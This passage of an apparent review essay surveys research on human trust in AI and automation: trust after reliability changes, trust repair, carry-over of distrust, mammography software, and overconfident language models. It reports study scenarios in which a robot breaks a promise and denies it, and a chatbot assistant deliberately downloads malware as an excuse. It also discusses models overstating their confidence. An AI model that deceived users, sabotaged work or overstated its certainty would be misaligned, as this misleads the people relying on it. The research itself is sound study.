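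The two models therefore differ greatly on what happens when a maker starts badly and then improves. Under Guo and Yang's model, early failures can hold trust back for hundreds of uses, while under the learning rule their effect on people's estimates is mostly gone after a few dozen. The students estimated reliability rather than rating their trust, so an estimate might recover while trust stays low. They also learned the right answer after every ship, which users of many AI systems do not. Even with this feedback, some seemed hardly to learn at all. In one condition, a model without any learning best described 47% of the students whose results clearly favoured one model. This apparent lack of learning was particularly common when the aid's reliability dropped only from 90% to 70%, and people might also miss an improvement of the same size.

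### When an aid became perfect and trust fell

In 2024 Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* that people may trust an aid less even as it improves. Participants saw each picture of blue and orange squares for just over a second and said which colour was more common. The 51 to 49 split made this difficult. An aid gave its recommendation before each picture. Over 300 pictures, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others, in steps of 10 points.

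Trust fell in both groups. The people whose aid improved trusted it less at the end, when it was always right, than at the start, when it was no better than chance. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time and became perfect after 150 pictures. Their trust rose over the first 200 pictures and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that developers should wait until a system is reasonably reliable, perhaps right about 70% of the time, before giving it to users.

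The comparison between the two starting points is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited the 70% group later instead of assigning people at random. During the first 50 pictures, the 70% group also trusted its aid less than the other group trusted the 50% aid, so a bad first impression of the 50% aid cannot be the whole explanation.

The lack of feedback is another possible explanation. Nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right, so they could judge the aid only by comparing its answers with what they thought they saw. If their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the share of pictures on which they agreed would be:

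agreement = own accuracy × aid's reliability + (1 − own accuracy) × (1 − aid's reliability)

A person who is right on 70% of the pictures would agree with a 50% aid half the time and with a perfect aid 70% of the time. The perfect aid would still contradict her on the other 30%, and she might count each of those disagreements as the aid's mistake. A person who is right on 90% of the pictures would see a much clearer improvement, from 50% agreement to 90%. This fits another finding by Rittenberg and colleagues, that trust followed reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own ability, if that confidence was justified.

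An AI developer may face the same difficulty after a real improvement. Users who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones are unlikely to notice that the system now errs less often, and as it improves relative to them, a larger share of their disagreements with it will be their own mistakes. Their trust may then stay low because they lack evidence of the improvement, even if they hold no grudge.

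### Reliance can change while trust stays the same

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the experiment with 80 people who answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Trust ratings stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse. But when the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer about two percentage points more often with each block of 50 pictures if it was improving, and about three points less often if it was getting worse. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant by itself.

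Holland and colleagues concluded that reliance can change independently of trust. However, people may not have noticed the change in reliability at all. Suppose that someone's first answers are right 70% of the time. She tends to be less sure when she is wrong, so she switches in 50% of disagreements when her first answer is wrong and in 30% when it is right. The results would change with the aid's reliability even if her habits did not:

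| | Aid right 50% of the time | Aid always right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she switches | 36% | 50% |
| Final answers that are right | 67% | 85% |

A perfect aid contradicts a user only when she is wrong, which is when she is most willing to switch. Her reliance and performance improve without her opinion of the aid changing. Better performance is therefore poor evidence that people have regained trust or even noticed the improvement. In Rittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, people performed better as the aid improved even though their trust was falling.

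*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. The 131 participants classified either geometric shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from what they believed was an AI. When the advice differed from their first-session answer, they followed it 74% of the time if it was correct and 35% of the time if it was wrong.

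The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 pictures. Its accuracy then fell in three steps to 45% before returning to 90% for the last 72. Performance dropped while the advice was poor and then recovered completely, and people's self-reported use of the advice also returned to its initial level. According to the article's discussion, trust fell during the poor phase and did not recover. But according to the abstract, trust rose after the decline in quality, so the result for trust is less certain than the results for performance and use.

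Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants beforehand to be cautious and to decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This hardly protected them from wrong advice, and they benefited slightly less from correct advice than participants given a more neutral introduction. A general instruction to be sceptical may therefore reduce reliance without making it more selective.

Clinicians can also accept advice that they trust less. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians an AI's recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The first four recommendations were correct, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning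 whether it was correct.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the clinicians trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They rejected about one in six correct ones. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation, before any feedback on that case. The clinicians had apparently noticed that something was wrong, but 28 of the 68 across both sets accepted the recommendation anyway.

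Trust declined over the 21 cases in one set and stayed about the same in the other, although the AI was wrong equally often in both. The sets contained different patients, and only one had a 45-second limit per case, so Choudhury and colleagues could not isolate the reason for the difference.

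## 2018–2026: what repairs trust after a failure or a false claim

After a system fails, its maker can improve it and wait for people to notice. The maker can also apologise, explain what went wrong, deny responsibility or promise to do better, either directly or through the system. Researchers call such responses trust repair. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines repair as an act by an autonomous system that aims to raise a person's trust after the system's earlier actions lowered it, a definition that does not require the system to deserve the extra trust.

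### Breaches of competence and breaches of integrity

Much of this research builds on an experiment in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), in which 200 students watched a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter told her that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough (a breach of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a breach of integrity). She then either took responsibility and apologised, or denied it and blamed office politics.

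The apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and the denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This match between accusation and response explained about 19% of the variation in how honest the students thought she was, but only 4% of the variation in whether they would hire her and 2% in how much responsibility they would give her. It had no significant effect on how competent she seemed.

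Kim, Ferrin and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people infer from a single act. People assume that competent accountants sometimes make mistakes but that honest ones never cheat. Suppose competent accountants misfile one return in 50 through ignorance and incompetent ones misfile one in ten. One such mistake then multiplies the odds that an accountant is incompetent by five. If honest accountants falsify one return in 10,000 and dishonest ones one in 100, one falsified return multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 100. An apology confirms the accusation, which damages trust a little in the first case and a great deal in the second.

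Denial is risky, though. In a second experiment, students who later saw evidence that the applicant was guilty trusted her less if she had denied it than if she had apologized. A company that denies an overclaim runs the same risk, because customers can eventually compare the product with the claim. Silence is also a poor choice. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that it neither disputes the accusation, as a denial does, nor shows any intention to improve, as an apology does.

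Coworkers who discuss a disappointing product may be harder to win back than a single user. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, had students, alone and in groups, judge the same applicant. The groups were generally harsher, except when her response suited the accusation.

### Is a false claim an error or a lie?

An overclaim can be an honest mistake or a lie. If a maker says its invoice program is right 90% of the time and the true figure is 75%, it may believe the claim because it tested the program only on clean, printed invoices, or it may know the claim is false. The clerks see the same 15-point gap in both cases and have to guess the reason.

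Trust may never fully recover if people guess that a false claim was meant to deceive them. In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied trust between people in a laboratory. Trust damaged by untrustworthy behaviour recovered once people saw a consistent series of trustworthy actions. But when deception had accompanied the same behaviour, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and equally consistent good conduct. A promise to change sped up recovery, but less so after deception.

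People can see a machine's false statement as a lie too. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, had 82 people play ten rounds of a shooting game against a small robot called Echo. Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, and then used it in the third round. It immediately exclaimed either that it had hit the wrong button or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pushed the button. In the next round, the players had their first chance to freeze Echo in return:

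| Echo's first reaction | Froze Echo after an apology | Froze Echo after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | 14% | 29% |
| Celebration | 30% | 60% |

Players who took revenge usually scored lower, because freezing Echo earned them about 58 points and the alternative power-up about 90. By the players' second chance, however, Echo's first reaction no longer made a significant difference.

Asked afterwards whether Echo had lied to them, players gave an average rating of 5.56 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even those who heard that it had hit the wrong button, followed by an apology, averaged 5.05. Players who were more convinced that it had lied also trusted it less (a correlation of −0.56). Blaming the broken promise on an error therefore did not stop people from seeing it as a lie, but it did help trust when Echo also apologised. Trust averaged 3.54 out of 7 in that case, compared with 2.73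 when Echo denied the error and 2.88 when it apologised after celebrating. These differences are fairly large, at 0.89 and 0.66 standard deviations.

Unlike most overclaims, which are about what a system can do, Echo's promise was about how it would behave. Every player heard the promise, so the experiment cannot show how much more trust Echo lost than it would have if it had frozen its opponent without promising anything.

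*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the difference between a maker who was mistaken and one who knew. 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, through two simulated military missions. In each mission, an explosion went off just ahead of them. The partner later explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from 1 to 5.

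| | Before the explosion | Just after | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error restored almost all of the lost trust in the partner's benevolence and integrity, but admitting a deliberate choice restored neither, and the partner seemed even less benevolent than before it explained. The results were much the same whether the partner was a soldier or a robot. A company might get a similar response if it admitted that it had known about a product's limits but had a launch date to meet.

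Still, people may judge a machine and its maker differently. Kox and colleagues point out that a robot has no intentions of its own, so its choices reflect its developers' priorities, and mistrust can spread to the developers. Users might therefore attribute an invoice program's wrong verdicts to incompetence in the program, and the 90% claim to dishonesty in the company. None of these experiments showed people a maker's exaggerated claim about a product and asked whether they saw it as incompetence or dishonesty.

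Advice for companies also conflicts. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication specialists have generally recommended apologising, while experiments on trust between people favour denial when the accusation is of deliberate abuse. Kox et al. cite some results with robots that match the accountant experiment and others that show the reverse.

### Apologies, promises and repeated failures

On average, what a robot says after a failure seems to repair little trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared some form of repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

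Individual experiments can look much more encouraging. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered or counted bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

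These percentages compare the same people before and after the apology, so they include any trust that would have returned without it. Esterwood and Robert's comparison with no repair excludes that recovery, which may be why they found a much smaller effect.

A return to good work can also make an apology seem more effective than it was. In Guo's master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), people built block figures with guidance from either a robot or another person. The guide gave wrong instructions in the second round. After an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in the person, which had fallen further, did not. But the guide gave correct instructions in the other rounds, which may account for some of the recovery.

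Repair works less well when failures continue. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, described by Innovation Toronto, 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these had fully restored trust after three failures and three attempts at repair, according to the University of Michigan. Robert compared the result to the rule "three strikes and you're out". This lasting distrust may be reasonable, since a robot that has failed and apologised three times has given people little reason to expect it to succeed on a fourth attempt. Esterwood was concerned that a robot that does improve after its mistakes might never get the chance to show it.

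*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used simpler forms of repair. A promise that a failure won't happen again is a claim about reliability. If the maker has not fixed the fault, the promise is a second overclaim, made to people who have just learned to watch for that fault.

Repeated apologies may become less effective because they draw on a limited stock of goodwill. de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, call this stock "relationship equity" and propose that it builds up or runs down over the whole relationship. If so, trust should be especially hard to repair when an overclaim is exposed early, because people have had few good experiences to set against it. This prediction comes from a model, and the experiments described here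 cannot test it well because most involved a single session.

Researchers also disagree about which words best repair trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which blaming external causes repaired trust most and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites other experiments in which apologies that accepted blame did better than denials, and denials sometimes did worse than saying nothing. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that justifications, promises and denials all worked.

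Some of the conflict may come from combining different kinds of trust in one score. In *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a preliminary study of unmanned ground vehicles, a vehicle that made promises seemed more benevolent but no more able or honest. If the study had measured only benevolence, the promises would have appeared to repair trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly preferred apologies that explain the error, but they did not agree on which apology they wanted for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Users may also prefer an apology without trusting the chatbot more.

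Compensation may repair trust better than words do. It was the most effective form of repair in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with repeated failures. Unlike an apology, refunding customers for an oversold product necessarily costs the company money.

### Words and renewed success

Better performance can restore a good deal of trust without an apology. When the advice in Love and colleagues' pixel experiment became accurate again, people regained a little over half of the reliance they had lost. This result is not directly comparable with the 44% in Naderi and colleagues' delivery task, which is based on ratings rather than reliance.

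In Yang and colleagues' picture experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points when people were right both times, and a correct one raised it by 1.2. By a rough calculation, an apology that recovered 44% of the loss would restore 1.6 points, about as much as one or two correct recommendations. If people use a system many times a day, its performance should soon affect their trust far more than an apology does. If they use it once a month, or have stopped using it, what the maker says may be its only way to restore trust.

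*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that no purely verbal strategy fully restores trust after repeated failures, but that "model updates", which it describes as showing that the system has improved, raise trust above its original level. However, Pareek et al. (2024), who proposed a repair strategy called Model Update, describe it as telling people that the developers have upgraded the model. If an announcement is enough to raise trust, developers can raise it by overclaiming again, this time about an improvement they haven't made.

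### Higher trust and better calibrated trust

Whether a repair helps depends on how much the user trusted the system beforehand. Suppose the invoice program is still right 75% of the time, and an apology raises a clerk's estimate of its reliability by 15 points. If he had overreacted to its errors and estimated 60%, his estimate is now correct. If he had already estimated 75%, he now estimates 90%, and the apology has caused misuse because he skips some checks that are still worthwhile.

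In Kox and colleagues' experiment, students rated their partner's ability at 2.4 after the explosion and 3.0 after hearing that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, even though nobody had replaced the sensor. Because every student heard an explanation, some of the increase may have come from walking on without another explosion. But the explanation itself was a reason to expect more missed explosives. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, too, the recovered trust came mostly from how the robot communicated and less from how competent it seemed.

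De Visser and colleagues pair trust repair, for people who trust a system too little, with "dampening", which lowers trust that is too high. After an overclaim, the same users may need dampening while they believe the claim and repair if they later lose too much trust.

Few of these studies can show which one people needed. Kox and colleagues relied on questionnaires, as did Guo. Sebo and colleagues also recorded whether people took revenge, and Naderi and colleagues asked whether people would give the robot the task again. None of them compared people's trust with how often the robot would succeed.

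Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021) came closer to testing calibration in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* by varying both the robot's reliability and the accuracy of what it told people. Their 32 participants dismantled vehicle batteries with a virtual robot. Accurate spoken feedback preserved trust when people could expect a failure, and made no difference when the robot worked reliably. That preserved trust may be well founded, since the robot's warnings proved true, but the result shows only how much people trusted the robot, not whether they relied on it at the right moments.

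Alhaji and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a remotely operated robot indicated its confidence in its sensor data. People became better at deciding when to take control, but their trust in the robot did not change.

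## From one system to the next: how distrust carries over

When neither an apology nor a repair wins users back, a maker can replace the product. Whether the replacement gets a fresh start depends on carry-over, the effect of experience with one system on trust in another. Some carry-over is sensible, because a successor may share its predecessor's code, training data or designers. A clerk whose invoice program was right 75% of the time might therefore form an expectation of the next one like this:

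expected reliability = typical reliability + carry-over × (old system's reliability − typical reliability)

Suppose he thinks that invoice programs in general are right 90% of the time. With a carry-over of 0, he ignores the old program and expects 90% from the new one. With a carry-over of 1, he expects 75% again, and with 0.3 he expects 85.5%. The right weight depends on how much the two programs have in common, which users can rarely see.

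### One faulty gauge among several

The simplest case is people using several systems side by side. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people steer a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but people seemed to combine their experience of both into a single estimate of the whole system's reliability.

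*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that Keller and Rice published in 2010. Each aid was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and people could follow or ignore it. An unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one beside it. Because this conclusion rests on what people did, it is stronger evidence about reliance than most later work on carry-over.

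With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half of the system. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one faulty aid, and the effect persisted. It was stronger when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed problems. If people had simply averaged seven perfect aids and one that was right 70% of the time, they would have expected each aid to be right 96% of the time, a very small loss of trust. So either the effect with eight gauges was small, or people gave the faulty aid more than an eighth of the weight.

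People sometimes judge systems separately. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, operators lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the others. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, point out that Lee and Moray's study was one of the few to run over several days, while most others gave people less than an hour with the system. Distrust may therefore carry over most when people know little about the system they are judging, and less as they get to know it.

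Rice and colleagues found that distrust can spread even when people have no experience of the other devices. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mishap, and to rate their trust in five devices on board. People who imagined the mishap also had less trust in other devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second study, in which 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning, had a similar result.

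The effects were large (a partial eta squared of 0.37 for the plane and 0.33 for the car), but these figures include the loss of trust in the failed device itself, so the carry-over alone was smaller. The carry-over may also have been reasonable, since a plane that drops its oxygen masks for no reason may have been poorly maintained, and that would justify worrying about the landing gear.

### Judging one algorithm by another

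In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies, with 3,724 participants in total, to test whether people judge an algorithm in one state by the failure of an algorithm in another. In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

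The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Similar stories produced almost the same difference in a nationally representative sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). In a further study, the difference did not depend on people's scores on a test of AI knowledge.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the result to people's belief that algorithms are alike. Their participants rated how similar the algorithms that do such work across the country are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the people who do it. In reality, the agencies buy their systems from different contractors or build their own.

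Every version of the story described a failure, so the comparison can't rule out that people already expected more mistakes from an algorithm than from a person. A study with 403 people makes this less likely. Some of them also read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Without this note, people rated an error by another algorithm as more likely than an error by another person (5.28 against 4.39). With it, the ratings were about the same (4.64 and 4.45). If people were suspicious of algorithms in general, the difference should have remained even with the note.

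People who had read about a failed algorithm also said they would be less likely to apply for benefits or consumer protection in their own state than people who had read about a failed official, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. All these outcomes were opinions or stated intentions, and nobody had to decide whether to give up real money to avoid an algorithm.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison that Longoni and colleagues lacked. In its first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. The assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for its own late work, disrupting everyone else's work. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

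| Group judged (1–7, higher is worse) | After normal conduct | After the misdeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The misdeed harmed the reputation of both kinds of assistant, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The last two rows come from a second study, in which 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and then judged AIs and humans in general. Participants thought worse of AIs in general after reading about a bad AI, but reading about a bad human barely changed their view of humans.

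Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after the misdeed, people still thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. People already had a low opinion of human conduct, so one more offence barely changed it. They had thought better of AIs, so an AI's misdeed could lower their opinion more.

An overclaim resembles this misdeed only if people think it is a lie. As with the accountant who filed a false return, people may generalize more from a dishonest act than from an honest mistake. Manoli and colleagues did not test mistakes. They also measured attitudes right after people read a short story, so their results cannot show whether anyone would use AI less a week later.

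### How much of an old belief people keep

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured carry-over between tasks in percentage points and recorded whether people let the AI answer for them. The 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar checks, 60% of the day-trip plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, and on each item people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

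People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was on average about 3 points higher at the start of the next, a carry-over of about 0.3. A simpler analysis gave 0.43.

Some people are optimistic about any AI on any task, which would produce such a pattern without any carry-over. The main analysis allowed for differences between individuals, but it may not have removed them completely because each person moved to a new task only twice. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task provides a better check, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks. That accuracy predicted people's first estimate on the next task, but it added nothing once the analysis included their own last estimate from the previous task. People carried over their impression of the AI, whether or not it was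 correct.

Biswas and colleagues treat a full reset as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because the same AI appeared to be doing all three tasks, and a system that fails at grammar might well be bad at planning trips. The researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task, but participants could not know that.

The effect on behaviour was probably modest. Suppose two people finish a task with estimates of 40% and 90%. With a carry-over of 0.3, they begin the next task 15 points apart. If the more optimistic person then lets the AI answer 30% of the items, the other would let it answer about 25%, based on how strongly estimates predicted choices in the experiment. By the start of a third task, the gap between their estimates would have shrunk to less than five points.

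However, people were slow to correct these beliefs with experience, revising their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Trust also carries over, as distrust does. Someone who has just watched the AI answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly will expect too much of its grammar. A good record can therefore lead people to misuse a weaker system, just as a bad one can lead to disuse of a better system.

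These three tasks involved a single AI. According to Biswas and colleagues, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

### Names, makers and updates

The note about different contractors suggests that makers can limit carry-over by explaining how a new system differs from the old one. Longoni and colleagues tested another remedy with 304 people. After an algorithm failed, participants thought another algorithm was likely to err (5.39), but less so if it only assisted a human decision-maker (4.30). The lower rating may not reflect less carry-over, though, because participants could have expected the human to catch the mistakes.

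An algorithm's error seems to reduce trust in other algorithms more than a brand's error reduces trust in other brands. Longoni and colleagues had 299 people read about a miscalculation by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and then judge another of the same kind. Participants expected more errors from the second algorithm (5.14) than from the second person (4.46) or the second brand (4.21). An AI company may therefore lose more trust from its competitors' overclaims than firms in other industries do. Distrust should carry over more strongly to a new product from the company that failed, since the company's honesty is in question as well as its technology, but none of these experiments tested this.

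Giving systems different names and appearances has had mixed results. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment in which distrust of one drone spread to three others, even though all four differed in colour, wing shape and size. In their own experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart home that adjusted the lights in four rooms. Half the students had a single voice assistant for every room, and the other half had an assistant with its own name and voice in each room. Everything worked in the first 12 trials, but in the next 48 the living-room system was right only 60% of the time.

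| Trust (0–100) | One assistant | Four assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Living room, before the errors | 47 | 45 |
| Living room, after | 21 | 24 |
| Other rooms, before the errors | 46 | 45 |
| Other rooms, after | 65 | 42 |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices helped people judge each room by its own record. But distrust did not spread under the single assistant either. Trust in the other rooms rose, perhaps because they looked good compared with the living room, or because people were still learning that those rooms never failed. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often students used the automation, so the result concerns only attitudes.

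How much distrust carries over should also depend on how similar two tasks seem, which people judge by human standards. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports experiments in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. People could therefore distrust a new system because its predecessor failed at such tasks.

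Updates can also cause problems because users have learned where the old version fails, as well as how often. Bansal and colleagues studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers sorted objects into defective and sound ones with an AI called Marvin, which was at first right 80% of the time. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or pay for one that was certain to be right. Once the workers had learned which objects Marvin got wrong, the researchers updated it. The team's results improved when the update added no new kinds of error but got worse when it did, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

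For example, suppose Marvin's mistakes among 100 objects are all on the 20 blue squares. A worker who notices this pays for a certain answer on every blue square, so the team makes no errors. The new version is right 90% of the time, but its ten mistakes are all on red circles. The worker still pays for answers on the blue squares and accepts Marvin's answers on the red circles.

| | Old version | New version |
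|---|---|---|
| Marvin's errors | 20 | 10 |
| Certain answers the worker pays for | 20 | 20 |
| Errors left in the team's work | 0 | 10 |

The worker has never seen the team fail before, so the better version looks worse to her. She may conclude that the maker overclaimed, even though the claim of improvement was true. In the experiment, performance settled again once people had learned the new pattern of errors. Bansal and colleagues also showed, in simulations of three high-stakes domains, that developers can retrain a model to avoid new kinds of error by giving up some of the gain in accuracy.

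An announcement could help users notice that the system has changed. But in the research on trust repair, the "model updates" that raised trust described the system only as better. Such an update might persuade the worker to stop paying for the blue squares, but she would still miss the red circles unless someone told her about them.

### Mammography software, 1998 to 2026

Radiologists have had two generations of software for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The first, computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD system in 1998.

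In an early study, published in 2001, Freer and Ulissey reported that computer-aided detection (CAD) increased the number of cancers found in 12,860 screening mammograms at one community centre from 41 to 49, a rise of almost 20%. In 2002, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased its payment for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for about three quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

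Larger studies found no such benefit. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD. After those seven adopted it, their biopsies rose by almost 20%, with no clear gain in the number of cancers found. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. CAD improved none of the measures they assessed. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it.

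The newer programs use deep learning, in which software learns to recognise cancer from many example images. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, which reduced the number of readings by 44%.

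The trial's final results appeared in January 2026. In the two years after screening, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women that AI-supported screening had missed, compared with 1.76 after standard screening. AI-supported screening was therefore no worse on this measure, though the difference was too small to show that it was better. It also found a significantly larger share of the cancers.

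| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton (CAD): cancers found | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Fenton (CAD): healthy women cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Lehman (CAD): cancers found | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Lehman (CAD): healthy women cleared | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| MASAI (deep learning): cancers found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| MASAI (deep learning): healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only the two figures within a row can be compared, because the countries screen differently and the studies followed women for different lengths of time. The increase in cancers found in Fenton's study could easily be due to chance.

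Radiologists had good reasons to distrust computer-aided detection (CAD). If it put two false marks on each examination and four women in 1,000 had cancer, a radiologist would see 500 false marks for every woman with cancer. Radiologists who had learned to dismiss such marks might well dismiss those of a better program too.

It is plausible that disappointment with CAD made radiologists trust deep learning less, but the evidence is indirect. In a 2022 article subtitled *Learning From Past Mistakes in Mammography*, Elmore and Lee used the history of CAD to argue for a policy of evaluating the new AI more rigorously, but they did not measure what radiologists felt or did. Fenton, Lehman and the MASAI researchers measured screening results rather than trust.

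The MASAI results do not refute it either. European screening programmes had mostly used a second radiologist instead of CAD, so the Swedish readers probably had little disappointment to carry over. The wide use of CAD in the United States does not show that radiologists there trusted it, because clinics received extra money for running the software whether or not anyone heeded its marks.

To test whether distrust of CAD carries over to newer AI, researchers could show radiologists the same marks on the same images, tell half of them that the marks came from CAD and half that they came from a new AI, and count how often each group follows the correct marks and the false ones. If radiologists who used CAD for years ignore more correct marks than their colleagues do when the marks are labeled as CAD's, but follow them as readily as their colleagues when they are labeled as the new AI's, their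 distrust has not carried over. Asking American radiologists how much they trust the new programs would not answer the question, because those who spent years with CAD are also older and more experienced than those who did not, and either difference could affect their trust.

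## 2022–2026: language models that sound surer than they are

Manufacturers usually make a claim about a product once, in a manual or an advertisement. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can make a new claim about itself with every answer by stating how sure it is. If the stated confidence is too high, people can trust the model less, or they can learn to discount that confidence and keep using the model. Experiments since 2022 have found both responses, sometimes in the same people.

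### How researchers measure stated confidence

Researchers usually find out how confident a model is by asking it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ended each multiple-choice question with a request for a number from 0 to 100, where 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. Models can also answer in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offered seven expressions from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, so "high" counted as 83%. A user who takes "high" to mean 95% will think the same answer is more likely to be correct than this scale implies.

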